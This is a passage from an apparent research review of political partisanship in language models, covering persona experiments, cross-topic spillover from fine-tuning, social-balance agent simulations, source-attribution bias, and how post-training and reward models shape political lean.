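Political scientists have long found that most citizens form opinions issue by issue, and that mainly people who follow politics closely hold a party's full set of positions. Those close followers probably also write most of the political text that models learn from. If so, a model could learn the alliances correctly but greatly overestimate how many people hold all of a party's positions.

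Telling the models that real people hold mixed views, or giving the characters more detailed life stories, weakened the correlations only by making the answers more random. Bang and colleagues got better results by specifying how closely each character follows politics and on which issues the character departs from the party. The models could portray an unorthodox Republican, but only when told how that person was unorthodox.

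Models that answer without a persona may be less extreme. Aldahoul and colleagues measured how much a respondent's ideology varies from one issue to another and found an average variance of 0.60 for models and 0.61 for Americans who call themselves strong partisans. By this measure, a typical model's positions are about as consistent as a strong partisan's.

In these comparisons, the models were given either the respondent's party or no persona. We still need a comparison that tells the model only that someone is a nurse or a country music fan, for example, and checks its guesses about the person's politics against a survey of real nurses or fans.

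### Parties in the United States and India

Almost all of this evidence concerns American politics. *Beyond Western Politics* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) also covers India. The researchers, who work for the AI security company Enkrypt AI, asked six models to pick the more plausible sentence from pairs that differed only in the party or leader named. Some sentences were flattering and others damaging, including accusations of embezzlement.

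The models attached 600 positive and 43 negative descriptions to Democrats, and 48 positive and 580 negative descriptions to Republicans. The results for party leaders were similar. For Biden, Obama and Kennedy, 93 percent of the associations were positive, compared with 6 percent for Trump, Nixon and Bush.

The models' associations with American leaders followed party lines, but party was a weaker predictor for Indian leaders. The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which governs India, received both the most positive and the most negative associations. Those for its current leader, Narendra Modi, were balanced between positive and negative, while over 70 percent of those for Atal Bihari Vajpayee, an earlier BJP prime minister, were positive.

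Kumar and colleagues suggest that Western text dominates the training data. The models may therefore have learned less about Indian alliances, or they may have learned them well but not prefer one side. The researchers can't distinguish these explanations because they asked the models which sentences were plausible and never who was allied with whom. A follow-up study could test whether models can predict which sentence a BJP voter would find more plausible, and which a voter for the rival Congress party would. A model that tracks the alliances should be able to answer for both voters, whatever its own preference.

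The American numbers also exaggerate the strength of the preference, as forced choices tend to. The paper's headline finding, that every model was biased in more than 91 percent of cases, is even harder to interpret because it counts consistent choices in either direction as bias. A model that consistently favored Democrats on half the questions and Republicans on the other half could score 100 percent.

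### Training on one issue and testing on others

If a model stores political positions as a package, training it on one issue should change its answers on others. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions. They trained one version on right-leaning answers, another on left-leaning answers and a third on balanced ones, all written in dry academic prose.

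The right-trained version moved right on most other topics, including criminal justice and the environment, and the left-trained version moved left. Opinions about jigsaw puzzles and other neutral subjects barely changed. Fifty answers to workplace questions, written with an emphasis on diversity and inclusion, moved the model left 90 percent as far as the left-leaning economics answers did. The balanced economics answers also moved the model somewhat to the right, so part of the rightward shift may come from training on economics, whatever the slant.

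These results clearly show spillover, but several details don't fit the idea that the models joined a side:

- Right-trained models became more likely to turn right at a fork in the road and to stir clockwise. They may have been responding to associations with the word "right".
- On prompts that invited extreme left-wing views, the right-trained economics model's extremism score rose from 0.11 to 0.31, on a scale from 0 to 1. A loyal conservative should have resisted those prompts.
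- A version trained to praise classical music took a conservative view of transgender people and a liberal view of the environment. Graham and colleagues think it had adopted the character of a snobbish professor, who doesn't fit neatly into either party.

The spillover was also much smaller in Gemma 3, an open model. Right-leaning economics moved it by 0.04, compared with 0.19 for GPT-4.1.

An earlier experiment found no partisan pattern. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of a Qwen model to name teams from the American South as its favorites and another to name teams from coastal states. The two copies changed in similar ways, and both became more supportive of gun rights and of abortion. A partisan pattern would have made the Southern copy more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal. Terry suggests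 that the copies may have learned to express strong opinions, or just become less coherent. Training on music may have had more political effect because the music answers conveyed a whole personality, while the sports answers were only team names.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause of spillover inside four small models. They trained left- and right-leaning versions of each model on each of six topics, then identified neurons, the basic units of the network, whose activity differed between the two versions. Some of these political neurons differed on every topic. Copying their activity from a right-trained model into the original moved its answers right on all six topics. Copying the activity of the other political neurons mostly affected the topic they came from.

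This looks like a mechanism for a political package, but there were nearly seven times as many general neurons as others, so copying them was also a much larger intervention. When the researchers froze the general neurons during training, spillover fell by an average of 20 percent, so most of it must have another source.

A model can also represent different kinds of political views separately. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, found different directions for economic, diplomatic, civil and social views in eight open models. In one of them, statements favoring free markets lay close to statements favoring civil liberties, although Americans usually associate the first with the right and the second with the left. Both kinds of statement favor freedom from government, so the model apparently grouped them by meaning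 rather than by who holds them.

All these experiments used existing political issues, so the models may only have learned which positions tend to appear together in text.

### The enemy of my enemy

Networks of agents allow a more direct test, because the researcher decides who is friends with whom. People use transitivity, or shared friends and enemies, to choose allies. Sociologists call the resulting pattern structural balance. We can write each friendly relationship among three people as +1 and each hostile one as -1. As *Structural balance in complex networks* (2026) explains, the trio is balanced if the product of its three signs is positive. Two friends and their common enemy form a balanced trio, since 1 × (-1) × (-1) = 1. A person and two friends who hate each other form an unbalanced one, since 1 × 1 × (-1) = -1.

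In *Large Language Models can Achieve Social Balance*, Cisneros-Velarde (2024) told three agents in a group how everyone felt about everyone else, then had them update their own feelings over ten rounds. Two agents could feel differently about each other, so each trio had six feelings and 64 possible starting points. Cisneros-Velarde ran each starting point ten times, under several wordings.

Agents running on Llama 3 70B ended in balance in every run under one prompt wording but in only 19 percent of runs under another. For Llama 3 8B, the share ranged from 0 to 98 percent depending on the wording. A model with a firm rule about how to treat an enemy's enemy shouldn't be so sensitive to whether the prompt mentions "opinions" or "appraisals". The Llama agents also usually reached balance by all becoming friends, which leaves no enemies for the rule to apply to.

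Agents running on Mistral, another open model, reached balance in at most 23 percent of runs. In two settings, the figure was 7.8 percent, the same as the share of starting points that were already balanced (5 of 64).

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of social simulations, raises a further doubt, because all the recent models tested could tell from the prompts that they were in an experiment on social balance. When the researchers reran the experiment with three changes, the share of balanced trios fell from 60.7 to 34.4 percent. Making the agents work out one another's relationships from conversation had almost no effect by itself. Giving them varied personalities lowered the share by 14 percentage points, and disguising the purpose of the experiment brought the total fall to 26 points.

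The agents generally understood who was hostile to whom but still failed to balance their relationships. An agent with two feuding friends typically remarked on the conflict and then stayed friends with both.

People don't always follow the rule about enemies' enemies either. According to *Keep Your Friends Close, and Your Enemies Closer* (2024), online networks tend to fit a weaker version of the theory, in which three people may all be enemies. Even that version predicts that people won't stay friends with both sides of a feud, so the agents were less partisan than the theory predicts people will be. Post-training that rewards friendliness could be responsible, though the experiment didn't test this.

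### When an alliance changes

In Cisneros-Velarde's experiment, the relationships changed from round to round, but the agents only had to choose their friends. No experiment described here tests how a model judges a third party's conduct after being told that the party has switched sides. The earlier example of a dockworkers' union that changes coalitions would test this. Researchers could add a measure, based on the "Who said what?" experiments, of whether a model sorts people by alliance without being asked to.

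The model would read a transcript from the council of an invented island. The council's eight members would form two alliances of four, each with two members from the north coast and two from the south, so a member's home wouldn't predict their alliance. The model would then have to say who made each statement. Unlike a person, it could look back at the transcript, so it would rarely be wrong. But with an open model, researchers could read the probability it gives to every name, including the wrong ones.

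Suppose a member named Vera made a statement, and the model gives her name a probability of 70 percent, each of her three allies 6 percent, and each of her four rivals 3 percent. Among the wrong names, each ally gets twice the probability of each rival, which suggests that the model has sorted the members by alliance.

The transcript then reports that Vera and a member of the other alliance have switched alliances after a quarrel over boat moorings, without changing their views. Both then make new statements. The model's near-mistakes about Vera's new statements should shift toward her new allies if it tracks alliances, but should still favor her old allies if it sorts people by their opinions. In a control version, the two would trade offices instead of alliances, to check whether the model responds the same way to any swap.

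Finally, the model would judge a gift that Vera accepted from a builder, either before or after she changed sides. In some runs, it would belong to one of the alliances but wouldn't be told to be loyal. A model that only tracks alliances would update its near-mistakes but judge the gift the same way each time, while a model that takes part in them would judge the gift more leniently when Vera joined its side.

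## Motivated reasoning: judging evidence by the side it helps

A model that judges Vera's gift more leniently once she joins its side has a double standard, but it may not be engaged in motivated reasoning. If everyone agrees on what Vera accepted and why, the model has no evidence to distort, so it must be applying a softer rule to her. A model might also engage in motivated reasoning by discounting every witness against its own side, yet still find against her because the case was overwhelming.

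Researchers usually see only verdicts, and different verdicts can also come from different starting beliefs.

### Different beliefs or different weights

In the earlier example, the colleague's account doubled the odds that a harassment allegation was true. Suppose travel records then suggest that the politician was out of town, which should halve the odds. Two assistants each judge two such allegations, one against a Republican and one against a Democrat.

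A skeptical assistant doubts allegations against Democrats from the start but gives both pieces of evidence their proper weight. A loyal assistant starts with even odds in both cases but counts only the evidence that helps Democrats or hurts Republicans. It counts the colleague's account only when the accused is a Republican, and the travel records only when the accused is a Democrat.

| Probability that the allegation is true | Skeptical assistant, Republican | Skeptical assistant, Democrat | Loyal assistant, Republican | Loyal assistant, Democrat |
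|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 50% | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| After the colleague's account | 67% | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| After the travel records | 50% | 33% | 67% | 33% |

The assistants give identical answers after the colleague's account, so a researcher who asked only then couldn't tell them apart. The researcher could distinguish them by asking before the evidence, or by adding evidence that points the other way. With that added evidence, the skeptical assistant's gap between the parties stays at 17 points, while the loyal assistant's grows to 33.

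### Playing a partisan

When a model plays a partisan, it could slip into motivated reasoning just by continuing the text. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) illustrates how this might work with the example of a person who supports gun control and sees data suggesting that a ban failed. The person first notes that their political identity is tied to the belief that gun control works. They then treat that belief as an established fact, find a supposed flaw in their reasoning so far, and conclude that the data show the ban worked. Their reasoning becomes more biased as it grows longer. The paper is about human decisions, which it models as pattern completion. Because language models do work by completing patterns, one sentence about political identity might be enough to start the same process in them.

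Yeste and colleagues found partisan judgments even without such a sentence. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, play 791 characters, each with a short biography and scores for cultural or moral values such as care, loyalty and authority. The prompts for judging posts never mentioned the characters' ideology. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked each character to place itself on a left-right scale.

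On a scale from -1 (reject) to 1 (support), a post lost an average of 0.10 points when it carried the name of Pedro Sánchez, the center-left prime minister, or Alberto Núñez Feijóo, the center-right opposition leader. It lost 0.19 points when it carried the name of Santiago Abascal, the radical-right leader. Left-wing characters penalized Sánchez least and Abascal most, while right-wing characters penalized Feijóo least and Sánchez most.

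The model apparently worked out from a character's values which leaders that character would favor, then judged identical text accordingly. It seems to have learned these loyalties from text. Left, center and right characters each ranked the leaders in the same order as the corresponding group of Spaniards did on average across 48 monthly polls from 2022 to 2026. But the match weakened among right-wing respondents from 2025, after the model's June 2024 knowledge cutoff.

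People may support an ally's post out of solidarity without finding it more convincing, so supporting a post isn't the same as weighing evidence. Posts about corruption also lost support under every name and in every group. It could be reasonable to discount these posts, because politicians have an obvious motive to accuse their rivals of corruption.

### Comparing left and right personas

In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) told six small open models to act as a typical, left-leaning or right-leaning social media user. The models rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to endorse each of 7,730 tweets from the start of the war in Ukraine. Half the tweets used slogans, name-calling, loaded language or appeals to fear, and the other half used no persuasion technique. The table gives the average ratings that the researchers'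 statistical model implies.

| Tweets | Typical user | Left-leaning user | Right-leaning user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without persuasion techniques | 2.92 | 3.36 | 3.43 |
| With persuasion techniques | 2.10 | 2.41 | 3.43 |

The models marked down persuasive tweets by almost a full point when playing left-leaning users, but not at all when playing right-leaning users. The pattern was weaker in 3,532 excerpts from news articles, where the models rated persuasive text 0.12 points lower as left-leaning users and 0.16 points higher as right-leaning users.

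The study can't establish that the right-wing personas were more easily swayed, because the inflammatory and plain tweets made different claims and the researchers didn't match them for which side they helped. If most of the inflammatory tweets expressed right-wing views, the left-leaning personas may simply have disagreed with them. A fairer test would present the same claims in both plain and inflammatory language, and include claims that help each side.

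The answer also depends on how we measure bias. In *Persona Setting Pitfall* (2024), GPT-4o without a persona strongly supported liberal value statements (average score 2.43) and moderately opposed conservative ones (-1.53). A Republican persona raised support for conservative statements by 2.43 points, to 0.90, while a Democratic persona raised support for liberal statements by only 0.41, to 2.84. The Republican persona shifted support about six times as much, but the Democratic persona ended up far more supportive of its own side.

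We can't tell from these numbers whether left and right personas are equally biased in judging evidence. To find out, researchers would have to show each persona equally good evidence for and against its side, as psychologists did in experiments that found similar bias in American liberals and conservatives.

### Taking the persona away

Persona experiments test a model's ability to imitate a partisan. To test its own disposition, researchers have to leave the persona out.

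*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four published experiments, which had 8,558 human participants, on ten mostly small models without a persona. In one of the original experiments, people gave their opinion of a 2007 energy law. The experimenters told some that they would have to justify their party affiliation, to encourage loyalty, and others that they would have to justify their opinion, to encourage accuracy. The first instruction made people agree more with their party, while the second had no effect. In another, people moved toward their party's position on oil drilling and immigration only after reading that the parties were deeply divided.

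The researchers checked whether the same conditions raised or lowered support among people and models. They used Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of conditions. It is 1 if people and the model always agree on which of the two produced more support, -1 if they always disagree, and 0 if they agree half the time. GPT-4o mini scored 0.53 in the energy experiment, so it agreed with people on about 76 percent of pairs, ignoring ties. But it scored -0.26 in the experiment on drilling and immigration, and no model matched people consistently. The researchers also had some of the models explain their reasoning before answering or follow a demographic description, and they still didn't match.

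The models' opinions were also less closely related to their judgments of the arguments than people's were. In the two experiments that asked about both, people's support for a policy correlated strongly with how much stronger they found the arguments for it than those against it, with taus of 0.79 and 0.90. For the models, tau ranged from 0.19 to 0.77. A model could therefore judge the arguments in a biased way without its opinion changing to match.

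These results are reasonable evidence that cues making people loyal to their party don't have the same effect on these models, but weak evidence that the models are impartial. A model has no party affiliation to justify, so the instruction gives it nothing to be loyal to. A model that always favored one party, whatever the prompt, would also fail to match people. Many answers were missing too. Only three of the ten models answered often enough to be included in all four comparisons, and Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't qualify for any.

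Kennedy, Imani and colleagues (2025), in *Through the LLM Looking Glass*, tested instead whether models prefer Democratic or Republican framing of the news. They had seven open models write a Democratic and a Republican article on each of 1,000 topics. They then showed each model its own two articles without labels and asked it to choose the one it preferred. All seven chose the Democratic article more often, from 52 percent of the time for Cohere's Command R to 76 percent for Microsoft's Phi-4.

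Some of the more balanced results were fragile. Llama, for example, chose the Democratic article 54 percent of the time and the Republican one 46 percent. When the researchers added a neutral article, it chose the Democratic one 49 percent of the time, the neutral one 34 percent and the Republican one 17 percent.

A preference like this could arise without biased judgment. The same model wrote both articles, and it may write better ones for Democrats, or write more slanted ones for Republicans and then mark them down for the slant. Human readers recognized the intended slant in a sample of economics articles 75 percent of the time, but that check didn't measure whether the political articles were equally good. To detect a double standard, the researchers would need pairs of articles that readers from both parties considered equally good.

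### Changing the author

Researchers can keep quality constant by changing only a text's supposed author. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral each write 50 statements on each of 24 contested topics, such as lockdowns and Taiwan's sovereignty. Each model then rated its agreement with all 4,800 statements under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no author. The others attributed the statement to a person of unspecified nationality, a person from China, France or the United States, an unspecified language model, or one of the four models.

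Average agreement exceeded 90 percent when the author was hidden. That figure is less impressive because the models were rating statements that they or similar models had written. Ratings that start so high also have little room to rise when the researchers add an author's name.

All four models agreed less with statements attributed to "a person from China". On international politics, agreement fell by 24 points for DeepSeek, a Chinese model, by 14 for Grok 2, and by less than 5 for the other two. DeepSeek's agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85 percent when it was attributed to "a person" and 0 percent when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its stated reason was that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. Grok 2's agreement with a call for universal health care fell from 95 percent to 0 when it was attributed to an American.

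These changes are large, but they don't look like partisan motivated reasoning. A model that favored Taiwan should welcome a statement supporting Taiwan's independence from a Chinese author, and a model that favored China should reject that statement whoever wrote it. Germani and Spitale think the models assign the author the view of the author's government and then judge the statement from that viewpoint. The models may in effect have answered whether the author would say such a thing instead of the question they were given.

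The experiment also bears on whether models favor other AIs. Three of the four models agreed slightly less with a statement when told that a language model, rather than a person, had written it. The differences were less than a point, but in-group favoritism would have had the opposite effect.

*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) describes a preregistered experiment that can show whether a model favors a source in general or responds to how well the source fits the argument. GPT-6 Sol rated a national-security argument about AI policy at 0.64 out of 1 when it was attributed to the College Republicans and 0.36 when it was attributed to the antiwar group CODEPINK. But it rated a civil-rights argument at 0.72 for the College Republicans and 0.74 for CODEPINK. A general preference for the College Republicans should have produced the same gap in their favor on both arguments. Sol may instead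 have lowered its rating because CODEPINK wouldn't normally make a national-security argument, though Loi cautions that the experiment doesn't isolate this explanation.

### When the source should matter

It is sometimes reasonable to consider who is making a claim. Suppose a report says that a carbon tax reduced emissions, and a reader can't check its data. A conservative institute might publish such a report 20 percent of the time if the tax worked and 2 percent of the time if it didn't, a likelihood ratio of 10. An environmental group might publish it 90 percent of the time if the tax worked and 45 percent if it didn't, a ratio of 2. A reader who starts with even odds should end up 91 percent sure that the tax worked if the report came from the institute, but 67 percent sure if the same report came from the environmental group.

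A reader who gives a source extra credit for admitting something that hurts its own side isn't being partisan, as long as the reader does this for both sides. An environmental group, for example, would get extra credit for admitting the benefits of nuclear power. A partisan would give the credit only to people who break with the opposing side. Phan and colleagues treat a similar asymmetry as political bias when a model calls one side's source "the respected analyst" and the other's "the partisan blogger".

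The source matters much less when the reader can check the whole argument. Loi separates three questions: whether the source would plausibly have made the argument, how credible the source is, and how good the argument is. A model can rate CODEPINK as an unlikely source of an argument without lowering its rating of the reasoning.

In an earlier exploratory audit, Loi found that Claude Sonnet 4 had no consistent rule for rating arguments that went against their source's usual position. The audit used arguments about Germany's debt brake, a constitutional limit on government borrowing. The rating of an argument for reforming the limit rose from 0.65 to 0.75 when it was attributed to Christian Lindner, a politician known for fiscal conservatism, because the model treated his change of mind as making it more credible. The rating of an argument for keeping the limit fell from 0.65 to 0.58 when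 it was attributed to a foundation the model classed as a likely opponent, because the model treated the attribution as doubtful. Most of the ratings in each run came from a single conversation, so earlier answers may have influenced later ones.

Even when a statement's source is informative, a model may not use it well. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) describes a test in which older models judged whether politicians' statements were true. Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 were most accurate when they saw the statement without its speaker or party. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* suggests asking the model twice as a precaution, once with the source and once without.

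### The same act by different countries

Prior beliefs matter less when the prompt states all the facts and the model only has to judge them. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) tests seven open models on international law this way. In one scenario, Russia's armed forces bomb an apartment building to kill one suspected militant, and 106 Ukrainian civilians die. The matching version swaps the two countries. The model has to classify the act, rate its severity, or make the legal case for the aggressor or the target.

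The researchers wrote 61 scenarios and used 32 pairs of countries. Half of the pairs were in conflict or political tension. The other half were controls, including countries on good terms, such as France and Germany, and invented ones, such as Valdoria and Kestran. For each of 5,600 pairs of prompts, Claude Opus 4.5 scored how differently a model had treated the two countries, from 0 to 15, based on loaded wording, severity, depth of argument, legal standards and blame. The last column of the table shows how often a model rejected the premise for only one of the two countries, for example by objecting that the events never happened.

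| Model | Conflict or tension | Controls | Difference | Rejected one premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B | 4.96 | 2.85 | 2.11 | 22.3% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 4.16 | 2.43 | 1.73 | 14.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 4.95 | 3.63 | 1.32 | 2.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.78 | 2.90 | 0.88 | 0.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 4.53 | 3.75 | 0.78 | 1.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2.87 | 2.23 | 0.64 | 1.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.95 | 2.45 | 0.50 | 0.7% |

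All seven models treated countries in conflict or tension less evenly than the controls. This is the best evidence here of a double standard without a persona, but the raw scores are inflated. When the researchers reworded the opening line of the prompt and kept the countries the same, the average score on a sample of the conflict and tension scenarios was 2.54. Swapping the countries raised it to 3.78, so about two-thirds of the score reflects ordinary variation between two long answers.

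Beliefs about the real world also explain part of the result, especially for the Qwen models. A model may accept the premise that Russia bombs Ukraine but reject the premise that Ukraine bombs Russia because it thinks that is false. When the researchers left out every pair in which Qwen3.5 122B rejected a premise, its score for countries in conflict or tension fell from 4.96 to 3.27. Users would still get unequal treatment, but a model can reject a premise it finds implausible without being loyal to either country.

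The researchers also recorded which country each answer favored. Among the answers that favored one country, 89 percent favored Israel over Iran, 89 percent South Korea over North Korea, 86 percent Ukraine over Russia, and 76 percent the United States over China. As with the posts about Ukraine, the models may have taken a side or just repeated the most common opinions in English-language writing. Claude judged the answers, and its own views may also explain some of the pattern. When the researchers hid the countries' names from Claude in a smaller sample, the share favoring Israel over Iran fell from 87 to 64 percent, and the share favoring the United States over China from 79 to 54 percent.

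The invented countries would suit the test that tells a model alliances have changed, because they have no reputation for the model to copy. Researchers could run the scenarios with Valdoria allied with the United States and Kestran with Russia, then run them again with the alliances reversed. The scenarios would also have to state why each country acted, so that the model couldn't infer a country's motives from its alliance.

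## How post-training changes partisan behavior

Post-training turns a base model, which can continue a text in anyone's voice, into an assistant that mostly writes in one voice. If the assistant shows less of a partisan habit than the base model, post-training may have removed the habit or only hidden it. If the assistant shows more, post-training may have added the habit or only made it easier to measure.

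### Base models and assistants

Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, compared 20 assistants with a group of base models in four ways. He counted phrases typical of Democrats and Republicans in Congress, had GPT-4o mini classify the models' policy recommendations, had it rate how positively they wrote about 290 public figures, and gave the models three political questionnaires. The assistants leaned left on all four measures. The base models leaned left on the first three, but much less, and scored near the center on the questionnaires. In the combined ranking, every base model was less slanted than the least slanted assistant.

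These results suggest that post-training added most of the lean, but Rozado warns that base models often write incoherently, which would make any lean look smaller than it is. Suppose a base model picks the left-wing answer 70 percent of the time when it answers coherently, but 60 percent of its answers are effectively random. Overall, it will pick the left-wing answer 58 percent of the time (0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 50). If post-training only made its answers coherent, the measured share of left-wing answers would still rise from 58 to 70 percent.

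Base models also don't write as one consistent speaker. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave the same 84 prompts, most of them unfinished sentences, to the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model continued "The Heritage Foundation promotes" in the conservative think tank's own voice, praising free enterprise and limited government. It continued a sentence about the American Civil Liberties Union with "We work to ensure that people in prison are treated with dignity". It called abortion access "a right, not a privilege" and Medicare for All "a disaster for the American people". The assistant described the two organizations from the outside and answered the question about abortion with arguments for and against.

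A model's average score can move left even as its individual passages become less partisan. Suppose a base model writes five strongly left-wing passages, each scored -1, and five strongly right-wing ones, each scored 1, so its average is zero. If the post-trained assistant writes ten mildly left-wing passages, each scored -0.2, its average is further left, but every passage is less partisan. Post-training could therefore have increased the lean that Rozado measured while also making Tam's model much less partisan.

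Tam suggests that the left lean other researchers have found may come from forcing assistants to choose between fixed answers. This can't be the whole explanation, because the assistants Rozado tested also leaned left when they wrote policy recommendations in their own words.

### Removed or hidden?

Tam compared the base model and the assistant along the direction in Llama's internal activity that had separated Democratic from Republican tweets. Across the 84 prompts, the base model's scores ranged from -0.50 to 1.25, while the assistant's ranged from -0.01 to 0.39. Tam also examined five features that responded to partisan talking points. They were active on some prompts in the base model but on none in the assistant.

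Tam then pushed both models' activity along individual features as they wrote. Pushed along a feature for attacks on Joe Biden, the base model called federal diversity programs "a joke", while the assistant still described what the programs were designed to do. Tam concludes that post-training leaves the partisan structure in place but disconnects it from what the model writes.

The best evidence that the structure survives is Tam's earlier experiment, in which pushing the same assistant along the whole direction made it write like a partisan of either side. That result also means the connection hasn't been completely cut.

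The comparison of scores is weaker evidence. Tam found the direction using the assistant's activity, and warns that a base model's score along it can't be read as left or right. One of the five partisan features was also active in the base model on prompts about a healthy breakfast and buying a car. The assistant's average score, 0.17, was on the Republican side even though its writing was balanced. About two-thirds of that score is a constant that reflects the congressional tweets used in the analysis. Much of the rest comes from a feature for formal writing with numbered points, which was more common in Republican tweets. The direction therefore measures style as well as party, and the narrower range of scores may partly reflect the assistant's uniform style. Tam studied only one small model, and other developers' methods may have different effects.

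### What examples, raters and reward models contribute

Supervised fine-tuning can change a model's political answers quickly. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models and tested them repeatedly during training with 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral.

One study compared two popular sets of training examples, WildChat and Alpaca. WildChat consists of real conversations with ChatGPT, and 72 percent of its relevant answers are neutral. Alpaca consists of instructions and answers that a model generated, and 67 percent of its relevant answers are supportive. Training a small Llama model on WildChat raised its share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. The same model trained on Alpaca became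 15 points more supportive of immigration and hardly more neutral. Both datasets were designed to teach models to follow instructions, so developers can change a model's politics without meaning to.

Preference training on standard data usually had less effect. It raised support on three topics by 1 to 27 points, depending on the topic and method. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the data, in which the chosen and rejected answers tend to take the same position and differ mainly in style. They then made 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. Training with direct preference optimization to prefer the supportive answers raised support for immigration by 53 points. An older method that penalizes a model for moving far from its starting point changed almost nothing.

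The left-leaning documents that Ceron and colleagues counted in Olmo 3's preference data would push the model left only if the chosen answers lean further left than the rejected ones. If both lean equally far left, the comparison doesn't push the model in either direction.

Raters can create such a difference even if their own preference is mild. Reward models usually assume that the probability of a rater preferring answer *A* to answer *B* is

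e<sup>*r*(*A*)</sup> / (e<sup>*r*(*A*)</sup> + e<sup>*r*(*B*)</sup>),

where *r* is the reward for each answer. If raters prefer the more left-leaning of two otherwise equal answers 60 percent of the time, the reward model learns to score it higher by the logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41.

In the idealized case, reinforcement learning then multiplies the probability of each answer by e<sup>*βr*</sup> and rescales the results to sum to 1. *β* sets how strongly the model follows the reward instead of staying close to its starting point. Suppose the model originally gave the two answers equally often. If *β* is 1, it will give the left-leaning one 60 percent of the time, as often as the raters prefer it. If *β* is 5, the odds become 1.5<sup>5</sup> to 1, and it will give that answer 88 percent of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) makes a similar argument about raters who like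 answers that affirm their own views.

The same formula is a reason to expect hidden partisan habits after training. Since e<sup>*βr*</sup> is never zero, ideal training can make a partisan answer very rare but can't rule it out. Some prompts, such as a request to play a party strategist, could make partisan answers much more likely again.

Researchers have found complex political patterns in reward models. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) found that open reward models trained on human preferences lean left, and that larger ones lean further left. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven open reward models with the survey answers of 60 groups of Americans. The models had very similar rankings of which party's supporters they matched best, with an average rank correlation of 0.83. They matched Southerners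 with less education best, and people with more extreme ideologies worse than most other groups.

Elle's result would be hard to explain if reward models had the opinions of educated liberals. But the result may be weak evidence about anyone's opinions, because a reward model that scores all the answers to a question about equally will best match groups whose members are evenly divided. Such a model could still slightly prefer left-leaning answers.

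A reward model's values may come from the language model it is usually built on, rather than from its raters. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. The Gemma-based models favored words about relationships, while the Llama-based ones favored words about individual achievement. One developer had trained a model of each kind on the same preferences, yet for "the greatest thing ever", the Gemma-based model scored "Love" highest and the Llama-based one scored "Freedom" highest. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the original base models.

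These values aren't partisan, but a partisan lean could survive in the same way. The reward model that corrects a base model can inherit its own values from human text, so developers may mistakenly think the corrections reflect only human judgments.

Finally, developers choose the assistant's character. If they choose a neutral professional, the model learns to describe political organizations from the outside, as Tam's assistant did. *Digital Pantheon* (2026), a project that simulates coalition negotiations, instead trains a model to speak for a party. Supervised fine-tuning first teaches it to say "we will" in place of "the party proposes". The paper argues that this changes only the model's style, and that the model would go back to sounding like an encyclopedia under hostile questioning. The project therefore adds preference training that favors combative answers over neutral or opposing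 ones. If the argument is right, a model given a partisan character can still have a tendency toward neutrality, much as partisanship survives in models given a neutral character.

### Training a model to be consistent

Phan and colleagues tried to train away double standards directly. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 responds to requests to criticize Christianity and Islam. It offered "a strong critique of Christianity" and listed harms such as persecution and patriarchy. For Islam, it refused to make "a blanket attack", then criticized particular laws and extremist movements and warned against condemning Muslims as people. Either answer might seem reasonable by itself, so a reader has to compare them to notice the difference.

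Their test uses 50 pairs of left- and right-coded subjects, including labor unions and the Chamber of Commerce, gun control and Second Amendment rights, and *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*. For each subject, they ask the model to describe it as good, bad, right or wrong, or to argue that it is, using five different wordings. This produces 1,000 pairs of requests (50 subject pairs × 4 judgments × 5 wordings).

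Another language model then grades the answers in two ways. For *sentiment consistency*, it reads both answers in a pair and checks whether their rhetoric favors one subject. Its instructions list 38 techniques, such as putting only one side's terms in scare quotes or demanding more evidence from one side. For *helpfulness consistency*, it reads each answer alone and grades how fully the answer fulfills the request. Both scores are percentages, and 100 is the best.

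A model could score well on consistency by hedging every answer, but its answers would be useless. One that argued forcefully for whatever the user wanted would be helpful, but it might use much harsher rhetoric against one side than the other. Claude 3 Opus, an older model, is close to the first extreme. It scored 48.6 percent for sentiment consistency, higher than any newer commercial model in the study, but only 24.4 percent for helpfulness.

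The helpfulness measure has a misleading name, because it doesn't compare the two sides. A model that fully answered every request about left-coded subjects and refused every request about right-coded ones would score 50 percent, and so could a model that gave everyone mediocre answers. Only the sentiment measure could distinguish them.

### How the reward works

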